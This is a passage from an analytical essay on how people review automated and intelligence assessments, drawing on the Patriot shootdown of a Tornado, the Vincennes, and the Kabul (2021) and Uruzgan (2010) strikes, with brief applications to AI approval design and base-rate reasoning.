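The query was not an independent check on the label, because the software had already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile. The crew therefore learned almost nothing new when they got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the two men on board didn't know about. With that fault, the jet would have failed to answer just as a missile would.

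Displaying the height and speed beside the symbol might not have saved the Tornado, because its flight profile fit the software's criteria at that moment. Watching the track for longer would have given the crew more useful evidence. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the jet would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed.

The crew also lacked information from outside the battery. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder if they had had a better picture of the surrounding airspace. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory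 factor, although a transponder without power might not have responded in that mode either.

The crew had followed the rules of engagement. According to the board, they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats, not on those specific to Iraq or on how to spot false alarms. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. That is fair, but several of the causes reinforced one another. The broad criteria produced the label, the silent transponder appeared to confirm it, and the training discouraged the crew from doubting it.

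### Rare missiles and the default setting

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. In the other shootdown, software misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after the aircraft's crew mistook it for an enemy missile site.

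The board described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said this would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

This is a base-rate problem. When missiles are very rare, many missile labels will be false even if the software is accurate. Suppose it mislabels a friendly aircraft on only one sortie in 10,000. Over 41,000 sorties it would produce about four false labels alongside nine real missiles, so about three missile labels in ten would be wrong. The actual risk also depended on how many batteries saw each flight. The board estimated that the some 60 batteries in the field had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

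Automation also had benefits. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board still recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

One of the most important choices in designing such a system is what it does when nobody intervenes. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must order each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. If an operator hesitates for 20 seconds in semi-automatic mode, the aircraft has that much longer to turn or slow down, whereas in automatic mode the launch may go ahead.

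According to the British board, the Patriot crew launched the missile at the Tornado, so they did more than fail to stop an automatic launch. Neither public summary gives the battery's operating mode, so it is unclear what would have happened if the crew had done nothing, and a different default might not have saved this aircraft. The default would matter more for a crew who were unsure, distracted or unable to agree in time.

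In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot and similar systems, stresses training and vigilance. People find it hard to monitor a system that is nearly always right and step in on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Teaching them which buttons to press doesn't teach them to recognise when that happens. If they can't judge the machine's output, their presence adds little, even when they formally control the launch.

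This fits the British findings on training better than it fits the crew's behaviour in the last minute. The crew noticed the track and queried it, so they were evidently paying attention, but they had little knowledge or information to challenge the label with. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published Hawley's analysis, describes the causes as a mix of human and machine failures. Telling operators to concentrate harder would address only a small part of that mix.

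### Why "trust it more" and "trust it less" both fail

On the Vincennes, the tracking computer showed a civilian code and a climb, while the indicator had briefly displayed a military code. A general instruction to trust the machine, which a navy might give its crews after such an incident, would not have helped the crew decide which of the two to believe.

If an army told its Patriot crews to distrust the machine, they would let more missiles through. In the earlier example, the machine labelled 13 objects as missiles, but four of them were friendly aircraft. A crew that always fires will attack all four aircraft. A crew that rejects half the labels at random will spare two aircraft on average, but will also let through four or five of the nine real missiles.

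Suppose instead that the crews watch each track for another 15 seconds, and that three of the four aircraft turn or level off in that time. If the crews can still intercept every missile after the delay, they will save three aircraft. The extra evidence helps them tell missiles from aircraft, whereas trusting the machine's label more or less across the board would only trade one kind of mistake for the other.

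Laboratory studies of trust in automation have found both kinds of mistake, but a reviewer needs to know which output to trust and under what conditions. The Vincennes' radar was a good source for the airliner's height. The Patriot's radar may also have measured the Tornado's movements well, even though the software misidentified the aircraft from them. Reviewers should therefore judge measurements and labels separately.

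### Showing the evidence behind a label

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens. Crowe suggested also displaying the word "ascending" or "descending". The word would have helped on the Vincennes, because a busy person can easily misremember a number from 30 seconds earlier or confuse it with a distance. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the cruisers' displays after the inquiry.

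A display of every reading would soon become useless. Crowe also wanted the captain to have a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Designers should choose the few readings that could change the decision and put them beside the label. For an approaching aircraft, these might be its height, whether it is climbing, and its latest IFF reply.

The same principle applies to AI systems that take actions on a computer. Suppose a coding agent asks a person to approve a step it describes as "remove temporary files". The reviewer should also see the command and the list of files it would delete. If the list includes a customer database, the reviewer can catch the mistake without understanding how the model works. With only the description, they would have to decide without being able to check it.

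A label on a radar screen, like an entry in the target database, should show its source. The "F-14" on the Vincennes' screens looked as if the system had generated it, but an operator had typed it after a colleague's announcement. A more useful label would have read "F-14, entered by operator, based on one Mode II reply, not confirmed". Somebody would have to enter this information during a battle, so the system should fill in as much as possible. It could at least have recorded automatically that an operator had added the label and that the tracking computer held no Mode II reply.

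Crews also need to know when a second reading depends on the first. If the Patriot's display had shown that the missile label already took the missing IFF reply into account, the crew would have had less reason to treat their own IFF query as confirmation.

### Naming the alternatives

A single label can hide how close the decision was. For a track like the Tornado's, a better display might have read "anti-radiation missile, or friendly aircraft with a failed transponder", and added that an aircraft would probably change course or level off before reaching the battery. This would have given the crew something specific to look for in the minute they had.

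Percentages could help too, but only if the designers test them in realistic conditions. If software is right 95 percent of the time in a trial with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, its missile labels will be wrong far more often when almost everything in the sky is friendly. The display should use the base rate for the place and time, and commanders should update that rate if the enemy begins a heavy attack.

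The list of alternatives will also be incomplete. A classifier can't warn the crew about a broken transponder if nobody designed it to consider one. Likewise, an image model whose only categories are "tank", "truck" and "car" may label a combine harvester a "tank" with high confidence simply because that is the closest of the three. Designers should include an "unknown" category and make sure that crews don't automatically treat unknown objects as hostile.

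The standing rules in the Gulf did the opposite by requiring crews to mark every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". On the day of the shootdown, airlines had scheduled ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas. Crist ordered the rule corrected after the inquiry. A neutral "unknown" label would still have let the Vincennes' crew treat the aircraft as a possible threat, while making it clearer that they had no evidence yet of what it was.

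### Waiting, and using the time to look again

The default should be to wait when there is time. A Patriot battery's software could calculate the last moment at which an interception would still be likely to succeed, and hold fire until shortly before then unless the crew ordered an earlier launch. If the track stopped looking like a missile, the software could cancel the engagement.

Waiting is risky because a real anti-radiation missile could destroy the battery's radar and leave nearby troops without protection from ballistic missiles. The crew may also need time for a second shot, or may face several missiles at once. Commanders should therefore choose the default response according to the kind of threat and how many missiles they expect, and review it as the fighting changes. An automatic response that makes sense against 30 incoming missiles could be reckless when nearly every track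 is a friendly aircraft returning to base.

The Vincennes' captain held fire while the airliner closed from 20 miles to 10, which at its speed gave his crew about a minute and a half. The aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet in that time, but he received a report that it was diving. The delay gave the crew better evidence, but nobody used it to correct the mistake.

A pause therefore needs a specific task. Crowe recommended that the officers responsible for air defence confirm important reports, especially those that change the situation just before the captain decides to fire. He also wrote that a crew can't double-check every piece of data in battle. But it can check the one or two facts on which the decision depends. For the Vincennes, an obvious one to check was whether the aircraft was climbing.

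In most uses of AI, waiting is much less dangerous than it is for a ship under attack. If a reviewer doesn't respond to an agent's request to delete a database, the agent should leave the database alone. If an AI system detects a fire in a factory, turning on the sprinklers without waiting may be safer. Designers should compare the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from acting late, and set the default for each action separately.

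### Practising on the machine's mistakes

Crews can pass every training exercise and still be unprepared. In May 1988 the Vincennes took part in a drill near the Philippines in which its crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft from among many others. They relied mainly on Mode IV, an encrypted military form of IFF. Mode IV was little use for telling whether Flight 655 was an Iranian airliner or an Iranian fighter, since neither would have given the American reply.

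Fogarty recommended exercises in which some practice targets fly like airliners and send civilian codes near simulated enemies. Patriot crews could similarly practise on friendly jets that have broken transponders and that the software labels as missiles. After each exercise, instructors should show the crews which reading could have revealed the mistake and when it became available.

Crews also need cases in which the machine is right and a trusted colleague is wrong, as on the Vincennes. If every surprising label in training turns out to be false, crews will learn to reject surprising labels. If half the labels are false, they may expect far too many errors in real operations. Instructors can first use plenty of errors to teach crews what errors look like, then run longer exercises in which errors are as rare as in the field. These would be expensive and often dull, but they would test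 whether a crew can still notice a mistake after hours of correct labels.

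## Testing a suspicion against innocent explanations: the Kabul strike of 2021

A reviewer can have current records and accurate readings and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. On 29 August 2021, American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for eight hours, and the people watching the video thought its driver was a bomber. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American food charity. The missile strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The civilian-protection group CIVIC (2021) lists three of his children and relatives as young as two among the dead.

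People made this misidentification, and the published accounts describe no machine-generated assessment of the car.

### Eight hours behind a Corolla

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport, where US forces were running an evacuation. The strike cell, based in Qatar, was trying to prevent another attack. U.S. Central Command (2021) published a timed account of the day by its head, General Kenneth McKenzie. In the 36 hours before the strike, the cell and the commanders at the airport received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them conflicting. The intelligence repeatedly mentioned that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla. It also pointed to a compound where the group was planning attacks, and as many as six drones were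 watching the compound that morning.

Ahmadi's Corolla pulled up at the compound at 8:52. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him. The car then picked up another man with a bag, and at 9:35 it reached a building that turned out to contain the charity's office. At 11:19 the men unloaded bags and jugs from the boot. At about that time the cell received secret intelligence that an ISIS-K leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies.

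The car stopped at another office building and was back at the charity by 2:00. Several men loaded the boot with what the watchers thought were explosives, and at 3:47 the car left with four men inside. Ahmadi dropped off his passengers one at a time. At 4:51 he backed into the courtyard of his home, about three kilometres from the airport, the closest the car had come to it all day. A man walked up to the car, the cell assessed him as a co-conspirator, and the missile hit at 4:53.

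### Two readings of the same day

The car matched the warning, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan and often appear in threat reports. A white Corolla was therefore weak evidence even if the warning was right. According to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, the military never tracked the Corolla the intelligence was about.

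The cell thought Ahmadi's first stop was a visit to an ISIS-K base. The innocent explanation is that he was collecting something from his boss on the way to work. In September, McKenzie said the compound was "very definitely" linked to ISIS-K because militants had fired rockets from it the day after Ahmadi's stop. Later in the same briefing, he said they had fired from near it. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who led the second inquiry, thought the intelligence was probably sound but that people had tied it to the wrong house and car. Said's explanation is more damaging than McKenzie's, because the house was the reason for following Ahmadi.

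The bag was a computer bag, and the airport bomber had also used one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* quotes Said saying that this "wasn't lost on people". But office workers carry computer bags too, and Ahmadi had just got this one from his boss. To judge how strongly the bag suggested an attack, the cell needed to ask how many innocent people in Kabul would be carrying one, as well as whether a bomber might.

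The watchers mistook the containers for explosives. Ahmadi had filled them with water because the supply at his home was unreliable. Someone who knew the city might have thought of water at once, though a can of water would probably look much like a can of anything else from the air.

The suspicion then spread to other people. The man in the courtyard was Ahmadi's cousin, who had once worked as a contractor for the US military. The cell apparently had no evidence against him except that he had walked up to Ahmadi's car.

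Some of the day's evidence suggested that the driver was innocent. He spent hours at offices, gave his passengers lifts in the late afternoon and went home. A bomber could have done all this, perhaps to drop off accomplices, but people also end ordinary working days this way. McKenzie described the drive home mainly as the moment when the car came closest to the airport.

### How weak evidence adds up

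An invented example shows how four weak observations can make analysts far too confident. The analysts are watching a driver who has a 1 percent chance of being a bomber, and they see four things that seem suspicious. They treat each as five times as likely if the driver is a bomber than if he is innocent, when it is actually only 1.2 times as likely.

To combine the evidence, the analysts convert the 1 percent to odds of 1 to 99 and multiply the first number by five for each observation. After four observations, the odds are 625 to 99, a probability of about 86 percent. With the correct factor, the odds are about 2.07 to 99, or about 2 percent.

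| Observations counted | Chance of guilt if each is 5 times likelier under guilt | Chance of guilt if each is 1.2 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| One | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| Two | 20% | 1.4% |
| Three | 56% | 1.7% |
| Four | 86% | 2.1% |

The analysts exaggerate each observation only about fourfold, but the exaggerations multiply, and by the end they have overstated the evidence about 300 times.

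Imagine 10,000 such drivers, 100 of them bombers. If 60 percent of bombers and 50 percent of innocent drivers do each suspicious thing, then about 13 bombers and 619 innocent drivers will do all four. If the analysts assumed that 50 percent of bombers and only 10 percent of innocent drivers do each one, they would expect about six bombers and one innocent driver to do all four. Their estimate for bombers would be fairly close, but they would have badly underestimated how many innocent drivers behave the same way.

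Nobody can work out the true figures for Kabul. The starting chance may well have been above 1 percent, since the cell had picked the car because it stopped at a suspected compound. But the cell could not then count that stop again as new evidence. Even a starting chance of 10 percent would have risen only to 19 percent after four observations with a factor of 1.2 each.

### When one fact explains everything

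Multiplying the factors also assumes that the observations are independent, meaning that among innocent people, and likewise among guilty ones, seeing one doesn't make the next more likely. This assumption is often wrong. Suppose a bank's fraud software flags a card because someone has used it abroad, when it was the middle of the night at the customer's home, in unfamiliar shops and for unusually large sums. The software might treat these as four separate warnings and multiply the odds of fraud by five for each. But a single holiday would explain all four. Once the bank knows the card is abroad, the other three add very little, so the combined factor is close to five. Starting from 1 percent, the chance of fraud would be about 5 percent, not 86.

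Ahmadi's job also made these observations likely to occur together, because a man who works for a food charity visits offices, carries things in and out of them and drives colleagues around.

Observations can also depend on one another through the person interpreting them. An analyst who is convinced by mid-afternoon that a driver is a bomber may write "suspicious" about nine loads in ten, whether they contain explosives or groceries. The note would then be equally likely for a guilty driver and an innocent one, so it should have a factor of one, but a commander would probably read it as new evidence. Similarly, ten warnings about a white Corolla are much weaker evidence if they all come from one intercepted call. No public account gives the number of independent sources behind the warnings in Kabul.

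Dependence between observations can strengthen a case as well as weaken it. Many innocent people drive to an airport, and many carry heavy loads or avoid checkpoints. If hardly any innocent person does all three on one trip, the combination is stronger evidence than the separate factors suggest. Reviewers should therefore compare complete stories as well as score observations one by one. They can ask how likely the whole day's events would be for a bomber and for someone who worked at the building where the car spent most of its time.

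### What the inspector general found

Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved in the strike, and reconstructed the day without relying on the earlier inquiry. The Pentagon kept the report secret and released a one-page summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*. Said found no violation of law and attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". The people he interviewed had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat, but it had posed no threat.

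The communication problems arose partly because the people involved were in different places. The teams operating the drones and other equipment could add context for the strike cell only through a secure chat, and CIA analysts were also elsewhere. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that the agency sent an urgent warning about civilians just after the launch, seconds before the missile hit.

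The video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch. Nobody in the cell noticed, and Said thought the child was easy to miss unless someone was really looking. Just Security considers this far too generous, since the United States had spent two decades carrying out such strikes and hearing that they killed children. It asks why the cell had nobody trained to look for children. According to Just Security, Said later told The New York Times that the video from nine seconds before the launch showed two children and four adults.

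The two errors were probably connected. A cell that thought Ahmadi might simply be coming home from work would have had more reason to look for children in the courtyard than one that believed he was a bomber meeting a co-conspirator. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* describes his children running out to greet him.

Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing during operations, and a review of how crews check for civilians before a strike. He blamed the process as a whole, citing "an aggregate process breakdown" (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). Steven Kwon, the president of Ahmadi's charity, was unconvinced and asked how there could have been a mistake if no one acted wrongly (KTVZ, *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*).

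Outsiders can't check much of this. Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* also questions the choice of an Air Force general to investigate a type of warfare in which the Air Force plays a key part. It argues that a panel with several members would have left more room for dissent. In August 2022 the Defense Department's inspector general published the title of a further review, *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan*, but classified the contents.

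### What the military knew that evening

The cell continued to see what it expected after the missile hit. The fireball was larger than a missile of that type should produce, and officials concluded that the car had been full of explosives. McKenzie later said the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. Within days of the strike, civilian explosives experts consulted by newspapers had noticed that the surrounding buildings were intact and nearby trees still had leaves.

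Other people in the military had doubts much sooner. McKenzie had ordered the first inquiry, an AR 15-6 investigation, within 24 hours of the strike. The New York Times sued for the file and in January 2023 reported on 66 partly redacted pages. According to Common Dreams' summary of the newspaper's findings, analysts reported within minutes that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours assessed that it had killed at least three children. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* adds that many of the sworn statements describe concerns after the strike about civilian casualties, and that the military knew of them by 2 a.m.

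About six hours after the strike, Central Command acknowledged in a statement that civilians might have died. But on 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called it a "righteous strike", and the military did not admit its mistake until 17 September. The pages don't establish that Milley had seen the analysts' assessment, but they show that some evidence against the official account came from inside the military well before journalists published their investigations.

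JURIST says the military never completed this inquiry. That is hard to reconcile with McKenzie's briefing, where he presented its results and called them a final conclusion. The released pages are only part of the file, so they are better evidence of what analysts reported that night than of how the inquiry ended.

### Giving someone the innocent case to argue

Said's main remedy for confirmation bias was to put a sceptic in the strike cell, a role the military calls a red team. Baldor's *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* quotes him as saying this person would tell the others that the activity "could be nefarious, if you will, but it could also be very benign".

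The best argument for assigning the role is that nobody involved in the Kabul strike took it on voluntarily. Said reported from his interviews that no one had raised a concern. Contradicting a whole room during an emergency is hard, but it is easier when it is someone's job.

Telling the cell that an activity might be benign would still achieve little, because everyone there already knew that. The sceptic should propose a specific innocent explanation and work out what it predicts. Once the Corolla had reached the charity's building at 9:35, an obvious explanation was that the driver worked there. If so, he would probably return to the building after any errands, take colleagues home in the late afternoon and then go home himself, quite possibly to a family. A bomber would more likely head for the airport or a crowd at some point. By 4:51 the driver's movements had fit the innocent explanation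 fairly well.

Even a wrong innocent explanation could have prompted someone to look for children. Without hindsight, a sceptic might have guessed that the driver was a trader or ran a taxi, but in either case he would still have been going home, where there might be children.

The sceptic also needs time. Ahmadi's car stopped only two minutes before the missile hit it, so a sceptic who started then could have done almost nothing. The sceptic should start when the cell settles on a suspect, and should give the commander a short written version of the innocent explanation before any decision to fire. Most of this work can happen while the cell keeps watching, so it would not have delayed the strike in Kabul. The cell was following several threats at once and could hardly have spared a sceptic for every car, but it could have assigned one to the Corolla, which it followed more closely than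 anything else that day.

The sceptic needs the original video, the intelligence that pointed to the house and an assessment of its reliability. A sceptic who sees only a chat message that reads "explosives loaded" gets someone else's interpretation of the containers, without the evidence to check it. The sceptic should also have a current list of charity offices, a direct line to analysts in other agencies, and someone to ask about ordinary life in the city. According to Just Security, the cell apparently didn't know that one of Ahmadi's stops was the office of an American charity. A sceptic who asked what the building was could have found a serious weakness in the case, but only if someone available knew the answer.

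It is harder to decide how much authority the sceptic should have. If the sceptic had a veto, one mistaken objection could let a real bomb reach a crowded gate, but the others could ignore a sceptic who only had the right to speak. A reasonable compromise would let the sceptic require an answer to one or two specific questions before a launch, such as who lives at the address. The commander could overrule the sceptic but would have to record why.

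The sceptic must also know who the commander is. McKenzie said the strike cell's commander had the authority to fire, while Roque, in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, reports Said's account that General Chris Donahue, who was in charge on the ground at the airport, approved the strike. These accounts may be compatible, but an objection that reached only one of the two commanders might not have stopped the launch.

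A sceptic who objects to every strike will soon have no influence, because the objection will be the same whether the target is a bomber or an aid worker. Sceptics should therefore rate how strong they think the innocent explanation is, and admit when it is weak. Their supervisors can later compare these ratings with what turned out to be true. The sceptic shouldn't be someone who helped build the case against the target, or whose next posting depends on the head of the cell. Commanders may also treat the procedure as a formality and become more confident simply because a red team has looked at the target.

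Said's inquiry didn't test whether a sceptic would have prevented the strike. An official told Baldor that better communication with support staff might have raised more doubts without stopping it, and the same could be true of a sceptic. Experiments that ask people to consider the opposite are a better guide to how much a sceptic would probably help. The military could also replay old drone footage of innocent and hostile vehicles to cells with and without a sceptic. It should count both the innocent people each cell would have killed and the bombers it missed, since a sceptic could save innocent people but cause the cell to miss more bombers.

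Organisations that use AI to flag suspicious behaviour could automate part of this work. If a bank's model flags a customer for fraud, a second model could write the most plausible innocent explanation and list the records that would confirm or refute it. A person could then check those records. The second model would need the transactions themselves, because a summary from the first model might describe an ordinary rent payment as "an unexplained transfer".

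### An unusual strike or a faulty method

Said called the strike unique and confined his recommendations to urgent self-defence strikes in cities. In a typical counterterrorism strike, he said, crews collect information for days. McKenzie agreed that the case was a poor guide to future strikes, since there had been no time to learn the target's "pattern of life", or daily routine. He also stressed that it was "not a rushed strike". Both can be true, because eight hours is a long time to watch a car but not long enough to learn its driver's normal routine.

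Wes Bryant, a former special operations airman who directed strikes, defends strike cells more generally in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He argues that self-defence rules exist because ordinary approval can take hours, days or even weeks, and troops under threat can't wait. He also says that a cell wouldn't attack a car driving down a road without further evidence, such as vetted intelligence about the people inside or intercepted communications that correlate with the vehicle. This is a sensible rule, but in Kabul the cell believed it had such evidence and was wrong to connect it to the car.

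Critics think the error reflects long-standing problems. Just Security argues that the cell used techniques the military had refined over many years, and that treating a common car, a bag and some water containers as confirmation reveals a flaw in those techniques. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, accepted that the recent bombing had primed people to look for another one. But he told The Intercept that investigators had made the same recommendations many times before, and that the recommendations don't address the quality of the intelligence, which he said is almost always the real problem.

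Evidence from other strikes supports this wider criticism. WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths* describes more than 1,300 Pentagon reports on civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, in which The New York Times found repeated cases of flawed intelligence and rushed targeting. People had also misread drone video before the Uruzgan strike of 2010, when no evacuation was under way. The Pentagon reports strongly suggest that the problem wasn't confined to Kabul in August 2021, but they can't show how often the method fails because they leave out strikes that raised no concern about civilians.

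Said and McKenzie are right that the threat and the deadline made mistakes more likely. Their confidence in longer surveillance is less convincing, because more observation helps only if analysts weigh the evidence correctly. In the invented example, a fifth observation would raise the analysts' estimate from 86 to 97 percent, while the real chance would still be about 2.5 percent. Several more days of video could have made the cell more certain that Ahmadi was a bomber, unless someone had used the time to find out where he worked.

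## Getting doubts to the person who decides: the Uruzgan strike of 2010

Several people had doubts before the strike in Uruzgan, a province of southern Afghanistan, and passed them on, whereas nobody raised a concern before the Kabul strike. On 21 February 2010, analysts watching three vehicles on drone video reported children beside them. They later wrote that the vehicles were driving away from the American troops whom the people in them were supposedly about to attack. A military lawyer saw no grounds for an airstrike. The captain who ordered one received a weakened version of the report about children and never heard the other two objections. US Army helicopters destroyed the vehicles, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12.

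People made this misidentification from drone video, and the published accounts describe no machine-generated assessment of the vehicles. The case is useful for AI oversight mainly because it shows how an assessment can change as it passes from one party to the next.

### Who could see and who could talk

The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed the night from the military's investigation file in a series of essays on Geographical Imaginations, beginning with *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. The passengers were mostly Hazaras, a group the Taliban had long persecuted, and were travelling together for safety. Some were looking for work in Iran, and others were students, shopkeepers or families on their way to see relatives or doctors.

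The captain's Special Forces team had landed near the village of Khod at about 3:00 with Afghan police and soldiers to look for a bomb factory. They could not start searching until 6:15. In the dark they intercepted Taliban radio messages calling fighters to gather. At 4:54 the crew of an American gunship found the vehicles five or six kilometres to the north. The team's air controller, an Air Force sergeant who spoke to the aircrews for the captain, replied that "those vehicles are bad", according to Gregory's second essay, *Under Afghan Skies (2)*. The gunship's sensors showed the passengers only as hot spots, so nobody yet knew who they were. At 5:34 the gunship left, short of fuel, and a Predator drone became the team's only view of the vehicles.

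| People | Place | Saw the drone video? | Means of communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | Florida | Yes | Typed chat with the drone crew and Kandahar |
| Predator crew | Nevada | Yes, with the best picture | Typed chat, and radio to the air controller |
| Air controller and captain | Khod | No | Radio to aircraft, satellite link to Kandahar |
| Special Forces command posts | Kandahar and Bagram | Yes | Typed chat, and a slow route to the captain |
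| Helicopter crews | In the air | No | Radio |

The captain had a laptop that could have shown him the video and the chat, but he had left it behind because it was impractical to use on the move. The Predator crew didn't know he was without it. When staff at Kandahar wanted to reach him, they typed a message to the crew in Nevada, the pilot radioed it to the air controller, and the captain switched on a satellite phone.

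A sighting in Florida also passed through several people before it reached the captain. As HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes the system, one analyst watched the screen while another typed what they concluded, and a screener forwarded it. In Nevada, the crew's intelligence coordinator read it aloud and the pilot radioed it to Khod, where the air controller told the captain.

### How a child became a possible fighter

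Gregory's third essay, *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, follows the reports of children almost minute by minute. At 5:36 the screeners typed that there was at least one child near one of the cars, and a minute later that the child was helping men load it. The Predator's camera operator swore and asked where, because he didn't think children would be out at that hour. The pilot asked why the screeners hadn't written "possible child", and why they were so quick to report children but not rifles. At 5:38 the screeners reported two children, and the pilot told the air controller there were "two possible children".

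He later explained that he said "possible" when the screeners reported something the crew weren't sure of. That was reasonable, since the crew had the sharper picture and hadn't seen a child. But the air controller couldn't tell that the screeners had reported two children outright and that the doubt was the crew's. Saying "Screeners report two children, we haven't seen them" would have taken a couple of seconds longer and given the controller both facts.

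The chat log is not public, so the evidence for the screeners' wording is a printout that an intelligence specialist at Bagram read aloud to the investigators. The specialist maintained that every such report before the strike was only "possible", but none of the messages the specialist read out contained that word.

At 5:40 the screeners typed that a man had helped a child into the back of a car. At about the same time, the crew saw what looked like a scuffle in the pickup, and the pilot radioed a "potential use of human shields" without asking the screeners. It is unclear whether both groups were describing the same event.

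The children came up again two hours later, in an exchange that Holder (2021) reproduces in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*. At 7:38 the pilot reported 21 military-age males, no women and two possible children. The air controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed about twelve, the pilot radioed "early teens", and a minute later the screeners agreed on "adolescents". They then reduced the number to one. At 7:40 the air controller said that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, although the report he was answering hadn't mentioned a child with a weapon. Holder points out that the situation on the ground hadn't changed in those two minutes, only the words people used to describe it.

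The screeners' leader, a civilian contractor, told the investigators that she had switched to "adolescents" after deciding that the children looked between 7 and 13, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations*. The air controller testified that an adolescent was someone of 15, "a young adult". He could therefore take her report of a child who looked 7 to mean a young adult, even if her word reached him unchanged.

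A lawyer at Kandahar who read the chat and saw the video concluded the opposite. He reasoned that, because the picture was so poor, anyone the screeners could recognise as a child must be fairly young.

Reports of weapons got through more readily. The pilot immediately reported a possible rifle. By the time of the attack, the helicopter crews had heard about at least three weapons and 21 military-age males, but nothing about adolescents or children, according to an account reposted in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015). The passengers turned out to be unarmed.

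### The warning that stayed in Nevada

Shortly before 7:00 the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. At 7:08 the air controller told the pilot that the vehicles were either trying to outflank his team or leaving to avoid a fight, and that he wanted to know where they were going. Two minutes later the lead screener, who had been following their route on a digital map, typed that they seemed to be leaving the area. The intelligence coordinator answered that they might be flanking and that it was too soon to tell. She wrote back that the vehicles were too far from the troops to be flanking them. He replied that some jets had spooked the convoy.

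The pilot never passed the screener's assessment to the air controller, who had asked almost exactly the question it answered. The screener didn't know this, and she and her colleagues were astonished when the first vehicle blew up.

The pilot told investigators that treating the movement as possible flanking was "the most conservative call", because it protected the troops. One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, thought a conservative call meant not firing. A later Air Force inquiry sided with the pilot because he had reported the vehicles' position and direction and left the interpretation to the captain. But the pilot had not kept to that sensible division of labour. He had described "definite tactical movement" in his first minutes on the scene, so the captain received the crew's interpretation without the screeners' competing one.

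### A precaution that became an emergency

At about 5:40 the captain phoned Kandahar and declared an "AirTIC", an unofficial Special Forces term for wanting aircraft nearby in case a fight began. A TIC, or "troops in contact", means that soldiers are already exchanging fire with the enemy, and declaring one brings aircraft to their aid at once.

The word "Air" soon disappeared. At 5:41 a duty officer at the regional headquarters authorised two helicopters to support "a TIC", and at 6:01 their base logged the same thing. One pilot said that the crews "got freaked" and rushed to take off. A radio message soon after take-off described 35 to 50 Taliban and trucks with heavy weapons. Nobody had identified heavy weapons in the vehicles. The captain had reported heavy weapons at 3:25, but that report was about Taliban fighters south of the village and came before the gunship crew found the vehicles.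 At least one crew member later learned that the team wasn't yet under fire.

The false emergency also brought two F-15 jets, which the captain had not wanted. They flew overhead shortly before the vehicles turned west, and he believed their noise had alerted the passengers. The Americans then took the turn for a flanking manoeuvre.

Kandahar's staff still understood the request as a precaution, so they didn't begin the drill for troops under fire, which normally brought a lawyer into the room. The crews who were going to shoot thought they were responding to an emergency, while the people best placed to review the strike thought there was plenty of time.

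### Who was awake at Kandahar

The director of the Kandahar operations centre said the danger was greatest between 2:00 and 6:00. All three of the centre's available senior officers were asleep during those hours. The captain on duty had been in the job for three weeks, had little training and usually monitored eight to ten operations at once. He answered the team's reports with "Roger, copy", and the log has no entries for two hours after 5:36. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official investigation, called this "a pretty passive kind of watching". The captain had instructions on when to wake his superiors. The director said the night's events met the conditions for doing so, but the captain saw no need.

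His counterpart in Florida had responded to the same events by doubling the staff at every position. More people then watched the video, but the screeners still had no better way to reach the captain.

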